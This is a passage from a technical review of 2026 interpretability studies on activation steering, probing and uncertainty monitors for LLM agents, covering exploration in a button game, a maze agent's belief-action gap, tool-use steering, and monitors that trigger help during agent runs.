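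The effect depended on both the layer and the token. With vectors of equal length, the push on the probability of the original letter rose from 0.065 halfway through the network to 0.215 three quarters of the way through. The push towards the meaning works out at 0.126 halfway through and slightly below zero at three quarters. Taking the vector from the end of the scenario, before the model had seen the answer options, cut the push towards the letter by 98.3%.

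These results apply differently to the two main edits to uncertainty. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues took their abstention vector from the token just before Gemma 3 output a digit, where the risk is greatest. However, their edit worked best in the middle layers, where Gao and colleagues found less of the problem. A simple test would be to keep the same vector but have the digit 1, instead of 5, mean abstaining. EAST also acts in the middle of the network, and it takes its activations from before the agent's thought, well before the button's name.

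A push towards one button can still raise average action entropy. Suppose the agent chooses Button 1 with probability 0.95 on half the prompts and Button 2 with probability 0.95 on the other half, giving an entropy of 0.20 on every prompt. A push towards Button 2 that brings the first group to 50/50 raises that group's entropy to 0.69 and lowers the other group's to 0.02. The average rises from 0.20 to 0.36, although the agent has become more certain on half the prompts. Testing both orders of the averages, as Rahn and colleagues did, does not solve this problem unless the tester also reports the two groups separately. Their results from whole games are better evidence against a one-sided push, which would have made the agent settle more often on the button it was pushed towards.

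Multiple-choice results may also not carry over to ordinary writing. Gao and colleagues applied the published Llama 2 vectors to open questions and had three language models score 918 answers. The refusal vector, which had strongly affected multiple-choice answers, did not measurably increase refusals. The sycophancy vector made the open answers more sycophantic, even though it had failed on the multiple-choice test.

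### Tasks where the edit should change little

Rewording the task tests whether a vector depends on particular words. EAST's vector still worked when the task described slot machines instead of buttons. A more demanding test uses tasks that the model already does well, where a sound edit should not change the answers.

Yuan and Vlachos ran this version on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which was right on 99.6% of questions whose conclusion did follow. Adding the vector cut its accuracy to 40.4%, and in all 298 wrong answers out of 500, the model falsely reported a contradiction. On three other reasoning tests, adding a constant to the label's score, without changing the activations, gave the same accuracy as adding the vector. Adding the vector only at the final label produced the full effect, but adding it only during the model's written reasoning produced none.

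The dose may partly explain this result. Yuan and Vlachos write that no dose restored the detection of contradictions without damaging the other answers. But their table for the same model lists 100% accuracy on the full benchmark at doses from 0.25 to 1, with a collapse only at 1.5, the dose they chose. A constant bias could also produce the perfect scores if the unsteered model already leaned less towards "follows" when the conclusion was false. The results at 1.5 are good evidence of a constant bias at that dose, but the table doesn't show whether a lower dose would have been harmless.

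For the button agent, the matching task is the history in which one button is clearly better. A vector that made the agent switch buttons regardless of the evidence would send it back to the worse one. The tester could also turn off the edit just before the agent names a button. If the agent still switches more often than it would without the edit, the vector works at least partly through the agent's reasoning.

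### A vector built from the round number

None of these checks deals with the length of the history, which grows as the agent's entropy falls. The missing test is to build a vector in the same way as EAST, but with the round number in place of entropy:

r = Σₖ Σₜ (T − t)(zₜᵏ − z̄ᵏ)

The symbols mean the same as in EAST's formula. The weight T − t falls from 49 in the first round to 0 in the fiftieth, so adding r moves the agent's internal state towards that of an early round. The tester would scale r to the same length as the EAST vector u and compare the two vectors' effects on entropy.

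If r has no effect, a steady count of rounds cannot explain EAST's effect. A positive result would be harder to interpret, because r would also capture some uncertainty. In an idealised game where the agent is evenly split for the first 5 rounds and decided for the other 45, entropy and round number have a correlation of −0.52.

A second version could use only rounds 21 to 50, when the history keeps growing but entropy is close to zero in most games. If that vector restored exploration, history length would be a serious rival explanation. If it did not, the tester could remove its direction from u, as Kumaran did with the two confidence vectors, and see whether the remainder still restores exploration. The test would take little compute, because Rahn and colleagues needed only about 20 GPU-minutes to evaluate each combination of layer and dose.

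### Features chosen by a score

Researchers usually choose which sparse autoencoder features to edit by scoring how closely each feature's activity tracks a behaviour, which is a further problem if those scores don't predict what an edit will do. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) examined whether they do in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*

In one example, Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Switching off the top-ranked feature hardly changed this probability, but switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though doing so altered the activations only a quarter as much.

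Suppose, for example, that two entries of an activation are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. A probe can then predict the output perfectly from the first entry, even though raising that entry alone would not change the output. More generally, observing a model's responses to prompts shows only how it responds to the differences in activations that those prompts produce. Guo and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about the model, no score based on such observations can determine the size, or even the sign, of the effect of an edit that changes activations in ways the prompts do not.

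They recommend estimating the effect directly:

α(Δ) = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

H is the activation, Δ(H) is the edit, F is the output of interest, and ∇F is the gradient of F, which measures how sensitive the output is to each entry of H. The average is over prompts, and each prompt needs one backward pass through the model. Across four pairs of models and autoencoders, this estimate was typically 2.8 to 4.6% as large as the probe's coefficient, and it closely matched the results of small edits.

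For features whose removal had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the sign of the effect in 91 to 97% of cases, compared with 17 to 35% for the probe. The probe scored below chance partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong, and many features were never active at the one token the probe used. The gradient estimate became unreliable for most features when the researchers steered at five times a feature's highest observed activity.

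The results in Little Alchemy 2 may have been weak because Pan and colleagues picked the features that correlated best with uncertainty and empowerment, when other features might have controlled the agent's choices better. Gradients are harder to use on the button agent, because it samples a thought word by word before choosing. A tester could hold the thought's wording fixed and calculate the gradient for the button's name, but this would miss any effect of the edit on the thought.

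### A plain instruction and the Bayesian account

The remaining comparison is with a prompt that asks the agent to be less certain. The unsteered agent committed early despite being told to explore, but its prompt also told it twice to press the better button a lot. A fair comparison would use a stronger instruction, such as a warning that the agent's current favourite may be wrong. It would set the steering dose so that both methods produce the same action entropy, then measure which loses fewer points. This would show whether the edit is worth using, but not what the vector represents.

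Bigelow and colleagues offer a theory that puts prompts and edits on one scale. In their account, a model holds a degree of belief in a concept, such as the idea that it should answer as a narcissist would. Examples in the prompt supply evidence for the concept, and steering changes its prior, the belief the model starts with. The two add up in log odds:

log o = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here o is the odds that the model follows the concept, m is the dose, N is the number of examples, and b is the log odds without examples or steering. The constant a sets the strength of steering, γ sets the strength of the examples, and α makes each additional example count for less.

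The equation makes three predictions. The probability of following the concept should trace an S-shaped curve as N^(1−α) grows, and another as the dose grows. The dose should also shift the point at which the model changes over, which comes where the log odds are zero:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

For example, with a = 1, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the model needs 16 examples without steering, 9 at a dose of 1 and 25 at a dose of −1. A small change in dose can therefore cause a sudden change in behaviour if the prompt is near the changeover point.

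The tests covered five personas, with up to 128 examples in the prompt. The model answered whether it would say a given statement. "Yes" fitted the persona for half the statements and "No" for the other half, so a simple preference for "Yes" could not produce the results. For doses left out of the fitting, predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98 in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, and at 0.97 in Gemma-2-9B. For concepts the model already favoured, the correlation was 0.87.

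The fit is impressive for an equation with four constants, but it describes averages, and most of the omitted doses lay between doses used in the fit. The equation fails at large doses, where answers drift to 50/50, and steering had no clear effect in phi-4-mini. The fit also cannot show that steering changes a belief, because a greater readiness to give the persona's answer, with no change in belief, would add the same kind of constant to the log odds.

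How the account applies to uncertainty depends on what the concept is. If it is "Button 1 is better", shifting the prior cannot make the agent less sure in general. Suppose the log odds are 3 in one game and −3 in another, so the agent is 95% sure of a different button in each. Subtracting 3 makes it undecided in the first game and even surer in the second. To make it less sure in both, the log odds must shrink, for example to 1.5 and −1.5, or 82% each way. That means giving the scores less weight, which changes the evidence term.

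If the concept is instead "I should keep exploring", a shift in the prior does make sense. It would have the most effect when the agent is still undecided. Adding 2 to the log odds raises a 30% chance of exploring to 76%, but a 1% chance only to 7%. Enough evidence would still outweigh steering of a fixed strength, provided the agent treats clear scores as a reason to stop exploring.

To distinguish these cases, a tester could write histories with different gaps between the buttons' observed averages, then plot the log odds of pressing Button 1 against the gap at several doses. A push towards one button would move the whole line up or down. Directed exploration would move it towards whichever button the agent had tried less, and the shift would reverse if the tester swapped the two buttons' press counts. If the agent gave the scores less weight, the line would become flatter. That could reflect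 real doubt or careless choice, so the tester would need the agent's stated confidence or its choices between bets to tell them apart.

| Check | Explanation it excludes if the vector passes | What could still explain the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector of equal length | Any disturbance of that size would do | Any direction the model uses |
| Shuffled vector | Any vector with the same entries would do | Any direction the model uses |
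| Real but unrelated direction | Any meaningful push unsettles the agent | A label or the round number |
| Reversed vector | Disturbance that acts the same way in both directions | A label or the round number |
| Dose sweep with valid outputs and clear winners | Broken output, or choices that ignore the scores | A label or the round number |
| Swapped labels and order | A push towards one name or position | The round number, or a general urge to switch |
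| New task description | Dependence on the task's wording | The round number, if the history grows in both tasks |
| Task the model already does well | A blanket push towards one response | A push that acts only when the evidence is weak |
| Vector built from the round number | A return to an early-round state | Noisier choices without any real doubt |
| Plain instruction to be less certain | A prompt would do just as well | Any account of what the vector represents |

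## When an internal state can be read but editing it does not change the choice

A probe can accurately read a state from an agent's activations, yet adding the matching direction to those activations can leave the agent's choice unchanged. Two studies from 2026 examine this failure and call it a belief-action gap. Other studies from the same year report edits that did change a model's choices. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers edited and what they counted as success.

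### Splitting regret in a grid world

Okcu and colleagues placed gpt-oss-20b in a maze drawn in text characters. The 9 × 9 grid contains walls, a key, a locked door and a goal, and the agent needs the key to pass the door. On each turn, the prompt shows the whole grid and whether the agent holds the key. The agent reasons, often at length, and then moves one cell left, right, up or down. The main results cover 200 runs and 3,194 decisions.

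This agent can see everything, so it has no reason to explore. The maze is useful because researchers always know the best move and can ask why the agent made a worse one. The agent may have misjudged its situation, valued the wrong outcome, or had the right beliefs and values but chosen a move that didn't fit them.

To tell these apart, the researchers estimated what the agent believes and what it values. For beliefs, they trained probes to predict the agent's position, whether it holds the key and whether the door is open. The probes used either the last three tokens of the prompt or the last three tokens of the reasoning. Together, their predictions give a probability for each of the maze's 142 possible states. For values, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers preferences from choices. It assigns values to states so that the agent's moves tend to lead to higher-valued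 states than the alternatives.

Let Q(s, a) be the value of the state that move a leads to from state s. If the agent makes move a, then

expected regret = E[max Q(s, a′)] − E[Q(s, a)]

where E averages over the decoded belief about s, and the maximum runs over the four possible moves a′. This splits into two parts:

belief-action gap = max E[Q(s, a′)] − E[Q(s, a)]

value of information = E[max Q(s, a′)] − max E[Q(s, a′)]

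The gap is what the agent loses by not making the move its own beliefs and values favour. The value of information is what it could gain by learning its true state before moving. In an example that Okcu and colleagues constructed, moving right has an expected value of 2.47 and moving up has 3.95, while choosing after learning the true state would yield 5.34. An agent that moves right has a gap of 1.48 and a value of information of 1.39, which add up to an expected regret of 2.87.

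The table gives the averages over all 3,194 decisions. For the "before" column, the researchers forced a move straight from the prompt.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Expected regret (the sum) | 0.681 | 0.582 |

The gap made up 69% of expected regret before reasoning and 46% after. Reasoning apparently brought the agent's moves closer to its beliefs and values, although the decoded beliefs became less precise. On states held out from its training, the location probe's top prediction was within one cell of the true location 96% of the time before reasoning and 61% after.

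Both parts of the split depend on imperfect estimates. On new states, the inferred values predicted 29% of the moves made before reasoning and 45% of those made after it, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. Poorly inferred values will often favour a move the agent did not make, and the calculation will then record a gap even if the agent acted on its true preferences. Some of the fall from 0.467 to 0.268 may therefore reflect better estimates of value rather than better decisions.

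The value of information has a similar problem. The prompt shows the agent's position, so uncertainty in the decoded belief may come from the probe rather than the agent. In 15 states, the researchers compared the agent's reports of which neighbouring cells were walls with the probes' predictions. The agent was right every time, while the probes were right 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the direction and on whether the agent had reasoned yet. A rise in the value of information from 0.214 to 0.314 is therefore weak evidence that the agent had more to learn.

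Three individual failures are clear without such estimates. In each, the agent walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly reported that the way was blocked.

### When the agent settles on a move

Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning at up to 80 points per decision and forced the agent to choose immediately. Over 1,276 decisions, the move that the agent eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the final quarter. They count the agent as committed once its most likely move stops changing for good. The median commitment came 49% of the way through the reasoning, with a median of 524 tokens remaining. In the 753 decisions where the agent also stated its conclusion, it did so a median of 523 tokens after committing.

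Researchers can identify the point of commitment only in hindsight. The preferred move changed six times on average before that point. Even when the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, the preference changed at least once more in 8.9% of cases.

The agent's uncertainty about the maze hardly changed as it committed to a move. The researchers asked it about the four neighbouring cells, the key and the door at successive points during 46 decisions. Around commitment, the average entropy of its answers fell from 0.392 to 0.336 bits, and their accuracy rose from 82.8% to 83.0%. Of 682 changes in the preferred move, only 14 coincided with a change in whether any of the six answers was right. Action entropy can therefore fall a lot with almost no change in uncertainty about the world, much as it does when the button agent commits early.

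### What redirected the agent

Changing the text of the reasoning had a large effect. Okcu and colleagues took the prompt from one decision and added part of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. When forced to choose, the model then assigned 60 to 67% probability to the move from the borrowed reasoning and 13 to 17% to the prompt's original move.

Inserting a short passage into the agent's reasoning often changed its choice. At 201 points, the researchers inserted a remark that the agent should double-check, followed by a claim that the second most likely move was correct. The agent switched to that move every time if its eventual choice had a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

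The activation edits used the last 12 reasoning tokens before the forced choice, or all of them if there were fewer. From these activations, a non-linear predictor estimated decisiveness, defined as 1 − H / ln 4, where H is the action entropy and ln 4 is its maximum. On new runs, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.771 with the true values. A baseline based on the length of the reasoning reached 0.644, so part of the signal may only reflect how far the reasoning has progressed.

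The researchers then added a direction associated with a particular move. The agent switched to that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random direction of the same length. Replacing a few dimensions of the activations with those from another decision never produced the intended switch. Replacing the activations of all 12 tokens at one layer redirected 20.8% of decisions to the other decision's move and changed 25.0% in some way. Skipping one attention or MLP step changed up to 29.2% of decisions. These last three rates are multiples of 1/24, so they may come from only a few dozen cases.

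Okcu and colleagues could read the agent's decisiveness but did not establish whether it can be changed. Their predictor estimated how strongly the agent favoured its move, whichever move that was, while their steering vector pushed the agent towards one specific move. They did not add a direction for decisiveness and check whether action entropy changed. They also had no steering vector known to work on this model, so they could not confirm that their procedure could detect a successful edit.

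### Beliefs about an opponent

The other study of the gap, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026), tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b on three games with hidden information. In the simplest game, two players repeatedly choose A or B, and a table in the prompt gives the points for each combination. The opponent chooses A with a fixed probability that the model has to infer from earlier rounds. The other two were a poker game with one hidden card per player and The Chameleon, a party game in which one player doesn't know the secret word.

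Linear probes on the last prompt token identified the hidden facts more accurately than the model did when asked about them in four of five settings. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, where the researchers used a cruder readout based on the model's word embeddings. A linear predictor given the raw history instead of activations did nearly as well as the probes on the opponent's strategy, which is close to a simple count of past moves. It did far worse on quantities that require more calculation, which suggests that the model had done some of that calculation itself.

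Sobotka and colleagues then used the probe weights to steer the model. They compared its choice probabilities under steering with those it gave when the opponent actually had the target strategy. In the repeated game, steering brought the two closer in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. The rate was close to chance for gpt-oss-20b in poker, and also in The Chameleon, where the steering vector came from the cruder readout.

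The 70% may understate how much the model uses this belief. The researchers drew the payoffs at random between 0 and 10, so in half of all games one option is better whichever move the opponent makes. In their example game, B earns 9.6 or 7.9 points and A earns 4.2 or 4.4. A good player should choose B whatever it believes about the opponent, so even a successful change of belief should not change its choice. If steering did no better than chance in such games and worked 90% of the time in the rest, the average would be 70%.

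The same point weakens their other main finding. They calculated that choosing the best reply to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. But in half of all games, a model can find the best reply without any belief, so a model that misses it has a simpler fault. One such fault was a bias towards the letter A. The models often gave the best reply a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled A, and much less when it was labelled B. With a newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, this difference mostly disappeared in games with two options but returned in games with three.

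### Amplifying one belief over another

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) report in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* that beliefs do drive choices. They tested Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-4B. In one task, the prompt makes a false claim, such as that New York is the capital of France, and then asks for the capital. The model reasons briefly before giving a final answer.

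Here a belief means a representation of one candidate answer, whether or not the model accepts it as true. To measure a belief's dominance, the researchers insert an activation from the reasoning into a separate run of the model, at the last word of the phrase "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then writes about Paris, for example, they count the activation as containing Paris. They repeat this across tokens and layers and compare the totals for the two candidates. This comparison predicted the final answer in 90% of cases, while counting mentions in the written reasoning predicted it in 73%.

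The researchers found a token in the first half of the reasoning where an activation encoded the answer the model would later reject and no layer encoded the answer it would give. They doubled that activation, added it to the activation at every tenth token from there until just before the final answer, and rescaled each result to its original length. This is a large change. If the original and added activations were at right angles and equally long before the doubling, the edited activation would have a cosine of 0.89 with the added one and only 0.45 with the original.

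An edit counted as a success if it shifted the two answers' relative scores in the intended direction, even when the final answer stayed the same. By this measure, success rates in Llama and Gemma ranged from 66.7% to 85.4% across the two tasks. With a slightly stronger edit, the answer itself changed in 28% of cases, compared with 4.6% for random noise and 6.5% for an unrelated activation. When the researchers forced the model to repeat its original reasoning word for word, so that only the activations differed, 19% of answers still changed.

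The two sets of results are therefore more similar than their conclusions suggest. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues moved the balance in the intended direction in 67 to 85% of cases, and Sobotka and colleagues did the same for strategies in about 70% of repeated games. Chance is 50% for both. With the text held fixed, 19% of answers changed, while replacing all 12 tokens in the maze redirected 20.8% of moves. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but neither pair of results supports a sharp divide between models that act on their beliefs and models that don't.

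### Two agents, two kinds of mismatch

Whether to call a tool is a more practical choice. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026) describes models that begin every step with a heading such as "Reasoning", "Code", "Search" or "AskUser". The steering vector is the average activation at the marker that opens a reasoning heading, minus the average at the marker that opens a tool heading. It is added only at the marker, just before the model writes the heading's name. On mathematics problems, adding the vector cut Llama-3.1-8B's tool calls from 1.93 to 0.35 per problem, while accuracy fell only from 51.0% to 48.3%.

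They also compared several directions of equal length in Llama-3.1-70B, on 200 mathematics problems.

| Direction | How well it separates code from reasoning headings (AUROC) | Tool calls per problem after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.945 | 0.235 |
| Linear probe | 1.000 | 1.235 |
| Random | 0.614 | 1.680 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 0.631 | 1.755 |

The probe separated the headings perfectly, but editing along its direction gave much less control than editing along the difference of means. A researcher who had tried only the probe's direction might have concluded that the model barely used this information.

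An agent can also use tools more often without getting more information. When Chen and colleagues removed the component along the vector instead of adding to it, Llama-3.1-8B's tool calls rose from 3.77 to 4.20 on vague requests that required it to question the user. But its two scores for recovering the missing details fell, from 54.8 to 15.5 and from 25.9 to 3.6.

The second agent browses websites. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a list of the available actions on each live page. Of the 2,071 actions it chose, 32.6% were not on the list, such as typing into a search box the list did not offer. A linear probe at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything, predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.80.

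Steering with a probe's weights corrected 85.4% of the errors and turned 7.0% of valid actions into errors. If these rates held for all actions, the error rate would fall from 32.6% to about 9.5%. A corrected action is one that exists on the page, but it may still be wrong for the task.

The researchers then presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a structured data format. The same vector fixed only 58.1% of errors and still broke 7.0% of valid actions. The percentages match counts of 35 out of 41 errors fixed with JSON and 18 out of 31 with the list, so the drop is probably real but its size is uncertain. The vector seems to capture something about the format as well as something about invented actions. Chen and colleagues found a similar mixture in Llama-3.1-8B. Their vector cut tool calls by 92.9% in the original format and by 63.9% when the model wrote its actions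 in JSON. A vector built from JSON cut calls in the original format by only 15.5%.

### Comparing the edits

| Edit | What the vector favours | Where the edit acts | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAST in the button game | More evenly spread choices | From the end of the prompt until the agent names a button | Action entropy rose substantially |
| Abstention steering in Gemma 3 | Answering or abstaining | Last prompt token, before a one-digit reply | Abstention ranged from 7.0% to 66.5% |
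| Okcu and colleagues | One particular move | Up to 12 tokens before a forced choice | 3.6% reached the target, as with a random direction |
| Sobotka and colleagues | A belief about the opponent | Before a one-letter reply in the repeated game | About 70% moved towards the target |
| Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues | One particular answer | Every tenth token, starting in the first half of the reasoning | 28% of answers changed |
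| Chen and colleagues | Reasoning over a tool call | The marker that opens a heading | Llama-3.1-8B's tool calls in mathematics fell by 82% |
| Aghzal and colleagues | A listed action over an invented one | The start of the field that identifies the page element | 85.4% of errors fixed |

The studies differ in model, task and method at once, so the table alone is not enough to tell which difference matters. But some studies varied one factor while holding most others fixed.

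The evidence is clearest for the effect of token position. Aghzal and colleagues steered at three positions, each with its own probe, at layer 18 and the same strength. At the end of the prompt, the edit fixed 41.5% of errors and broke 10.8% of valid actions. At the start of the field that identifies the page element, it fixed 82.9% and broke 7.0%. At the first token of that field's content, it fixed 46.3% and broke 19.4%. The probes detected errors easily at both later positions, so how easily a probe detected errors did not predict how well the edit corrected them.

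The effect of an edit also depends on its dose. In the best layer at the best position, the share of errors fixed rose from 43.9% at a dose of 10 to 85.4% at 40, then fell to 48.8% at 60 and zero at 80. Testing only the highest dose would therefore have shown no useful control.

The comparison in Llama-3.1-70B shows that the way researchers build the vector also affects how well it steers. This may partly explain why Sobotka and colleagues got weak steering, since they used probe weights and chose the layer where the probe worked best. For the opponent's strategy in Llama-3.1-70B, that was layer 10 of 80, far earlier than the middle layers where most of the successful edits acted. But probe weights can work, since Aghzal and colleagues also used them and got strong control.

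Finally, an edit can work partly by changing what the model writes before it answers. In experiments by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, edits changed 28% of answers, but 19% when the researchers held the text fixed. An edit made just before a forced choice, as in the maze, can't work this way because the model writes nothing between the edit and the choice.

### Explanations still without a direct test

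EAST is meant to make an agent less decided, while the failed maze edit was meant to make an agent choose a specified move. The first may be easier. Suppose one of four moves has a probability of 0.92 and the others share the rest equally. Lowering the favourite's score by 1 reduces its probability to 0.81 and raises action entropy from 0.37 to 0.70. Raising one rival's score by 1 increases that rival's probability from 0.027 to 0.069, so the favourite remains the most likely move. An edit large enough to spread an agent's choices can therefore be too small to make it choose a specified move. No study has tested this by comparing the two kinds of edit in the same agent.

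The number of edited tokens may also matter. EAST edits the whole thought, whereas the maze edit changed at most 12 tokens in reasoning with a median length of 1,480 tokens. The model could still attend to all the earlier, unedited tokens. But this can't be the whole explanation, because inserting a remark of perhaps 20 tokens usually changed the move, and edits at a single heading marker worked well. Chen and colleagues suggest that the heading concentrates the decision in one token, which would make that token unusually easy to control. The repeated game doesn't fit this idea well, since the reply there was also a single letter but steering was weak. However, that vector represented a belief about the opponent, which the model still had to combine with the payoffs.

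Late edits may fail because the agent has already committed to a move. The inserted sentence worked less often when the agent strongly favoured a move, and a weak relationship remained after the researchers accounted for how far the reasoning had progressed (a partial correlation of −0.175). This evidence comes only from edits to text. Okcu and colleagues did not divide the activation edits in the same way, so it is unknown whether steering would have worked better before commitment. An early signal also does not mean a decision is final. The web agent's errors were partly predictable from the prompt, perhaps because some pages lack the search box the model tends to look for, yet steering worked best after the model had started writing its action.

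The maze would be a good place to test these explanations together. Okcu and colleagues have already measured action entropy at 98,310 points in the agent's reasoning, using a single forced choice at each point where EAST uses 25 completions. A researcher could build an EAST vector from the activations at these points, treating each decision as EAST treats a game. Adding the vector to 12 tokens or to the whole reasoning, before or after the agent commits to a move, would show whether the amount of reasoning edited or the timing matters. The researcher should record both action entropy and the share of moves that change in each run. Because decisiveness rises with the length of the reasoning, the test would also need a comparison vector built from token position alone.

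## Using uncertainty signals in deployed agents

Operators whose agents commit too early or hesitate too long want better results and do not need to know what a vector represents. They have several options besides editing activations.

| Option | Access the operator needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Changed prompt | The prompt | Test runs |
| Outside rule or statistical tool | The prompt, the list of options and their past results | A statistical model of the task |
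| Monitor that triggers help | Token probabilities or activations, and control over the run | Many repeated runs to train it |
| Direct edit | Activations, while the model runs | A vector, and a search for the dose that has to be repeated when the setting or model changes |

The methods are only roughly ordered by effort. Building a vector can take less computing than training a good monitor, but editing with it requires the deepest access to the model, and the side effects are the hardest to check.

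### Changing the prompt

Changing the prompt can push an agent toward or away from exploration, as a single added sentence did with GPT-4.1 on Park and colleagues' grid maps. *Steer Like the LLM* reports that activation steering often does worse than prompting. An operator who tries an activation edit should therefore compare it with the best prompt they have found, not with the original one.

Telling an agent to explore does little if it can't work out which actions would be informative. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose experiments from seven datasets in chemistry, materials and protein design. Each dataset lists results for 301 to about 159,000 possible experiments, so results could be looked up instead of measured in a laboratory. Each model picked 3 to 10 experiments per round for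 ten rounds.

The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how uncertain each experiment's outcome was, then scored how strongly the language models favoured experiments with uncertain outcomes. Models that reasoned before choosing avoided these experiments more than any prediction-based statistical strategy did, including one that always takes the highest prediction. The researchers then added an instruction to look for under-explored regions with high uncertainty. When the prompt hid the chemistry behind neutral words, the score rose from about −2.8 by between 0.04 and 0.44. When the prompt used the real names, the score did not clearly rise. Three direct measures of exploration did not change significantly with either version of the prompt. The researchers tested only one wording of the instruction, and another might work better.

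Removing information from the prompt had a larger effect in one dataset, where the best ligand was an obscure compound, CgMe-PPh. GPT-5.4 picked it in 5.6% of its selections when the prompt used real names and descriptions, and in 48.5% when neutral words replaced them. With the real names, it mostly picked X-Phos, a far better-known ligand. But the chemical information helped slightly on average across the datasets, so hiding names is not a general remedy.

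### Supplying uncertainty from outside

The same researchers gave the language models a tool that fitted a statistical model to past results and suggested experiments, weighing predicted value against uncertainty if asked. Another language model read their reasoning and scored how much they said they intended to explore. These scores hardly tracked how much the models explored until they had the tool.

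The researchers conclude that the models try to explore but can't identify the informative experiments. The tool result supports this, because if the models' talk about exploring were empty, it should not start to predict their choices once uncertainty estimates are available.

The tool closed about half the gap in the uncertainty score between the models and strategies such as UCB. The researchers then removed the list of past results from the prompt, so a model could learn from those results only through the tool. This brought the score into the range of Thompson sampling, which picks each option with a probability equal to its chance of being the best.

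The paper's claim that removing the history removes the failure is too strong. In a follow-up with GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, using real names, the experiments chosen with the tool scored 0.23 to 0.36 below random choice on a measure of novelty. Removing the history narrowed this gap by only 0.04 to 0.06. Random choice is not the ideal, but UCB scored only 0.14 to 0.17 below it on the same datasets.

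The extra exploration from the tool or the missing history also did not clearly improve the final results, and no set-up beat the best statistical model on average. An operator who already has such a model might do as well by letting it choose. The language models beat it on two of the seven datasets, however, so their knowledge sometimes helps. The study's roughly 100,000 model calls cost about $2,400, so many operators could afford a smaller comparison on their own task.

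Most agents can't use this approach, because this kind of statistical model needs a fixed list of options and a numerical result for each. An agent that edits files or browses the web usually has neither.

### Monitors that call for help

A monitor intervenes only when some measure of the agent's uncertainty crosses a threshold. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *From Uncertainty to Action*. They call the intervention "steering", but they insert a message into the agent's context and don't edit its activations. The message came from the agent's own reflection, a critic that checked the work so far, a stronger model that wrote the next action, or an adviser with notes on common failures.

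The researchers recorded 1,864 runs by two agents, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B. The tasks were writing code for simulated apps (AppWorld), doing chores in a text world (ALFWorld) and buying products in a simulated shop (WebShop). They then went back to every step of each run except the last, inserted each kind of message in turn, and let the agent finish. This produced about 82,000 alternative endings, or 44 per run.

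A classifier using 14 measures of uncertainty distinguished failed AppWorld runs from successful ones with an AUROC of up to 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen. A monitor this imprecise will interrupt some runs that would have succeeded. Those runs would have received the full score anyway, so an interruption cannot raise it. Interrupting successful AppWorld runs with a message at a random step lowered their average score by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen, depending on the kind of message.

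Chance may explain part of that loss, since an agent that succeeded once might fail when it repeats the remaining steps, even without a message. But the loss is large enough to matter. Gemma completed 69.0% of the AppWorld tasks. At the highest rate of harm, interrupting every run would lose 0.69 × 14, or 9.7 points, and the messages would have to turn 31% of the failed runs into successes to make up for it. Interrupting only a tenth of the successful runs would lose about 1 point.

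Uncertainty was an even poorer guide to when to intervene. The measures that best detected failing runs were not the ones that best identified the steps where a message helped. The measure that best ranked steps by how much a message helped was the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether its own output was right. Across failed runs, the median rank correlation between this probability and the benefit of the adviser's messages was only 0.15. Finding the agent's mistake would not solve this problem, because in runs that a message could rescue, the first mistake tended to come in the last third, while messages helped most in the middle.

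Li and colleagues therefore trained a monitor, VoS (Value of Steering), on the recorded endings. For each step t, it uses the uncertainty measures to estimate V(t), the expected change in the final score if the adviser's message goes in at that step. During a live run, it intervenes at the first step where

V(t) ≥ θ

The monitor can also review a finished run and, if the highest estimate reaches θ, restart from the step where it occurred. The researchers set θ so that the highest estimate exceeded it in only a fraction α of successful training runs. With α = 10%, the monitor should interrupt about one successful run in ten. They chose α between 5% and 30% based on performance on the training runs, and the monitor may interrupt a different fraction of successful runs on new data.

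| Task and agent | Score without a monitor | VoS during the run | VoS after the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Gemma | 69.0 | 73.6 | 73.4 |
| AppWorld, Qwen | 65.5 | 66.6 | 66.5 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 74.5 | 82.6 | 85.2 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 52.5 | 71.1 | 78.4 |
| WebShop, Gemma | 66.7 | 72.6 | 72.3 |
| WebShop, Qwen | 62.5 | 65.6 | 67.1 |

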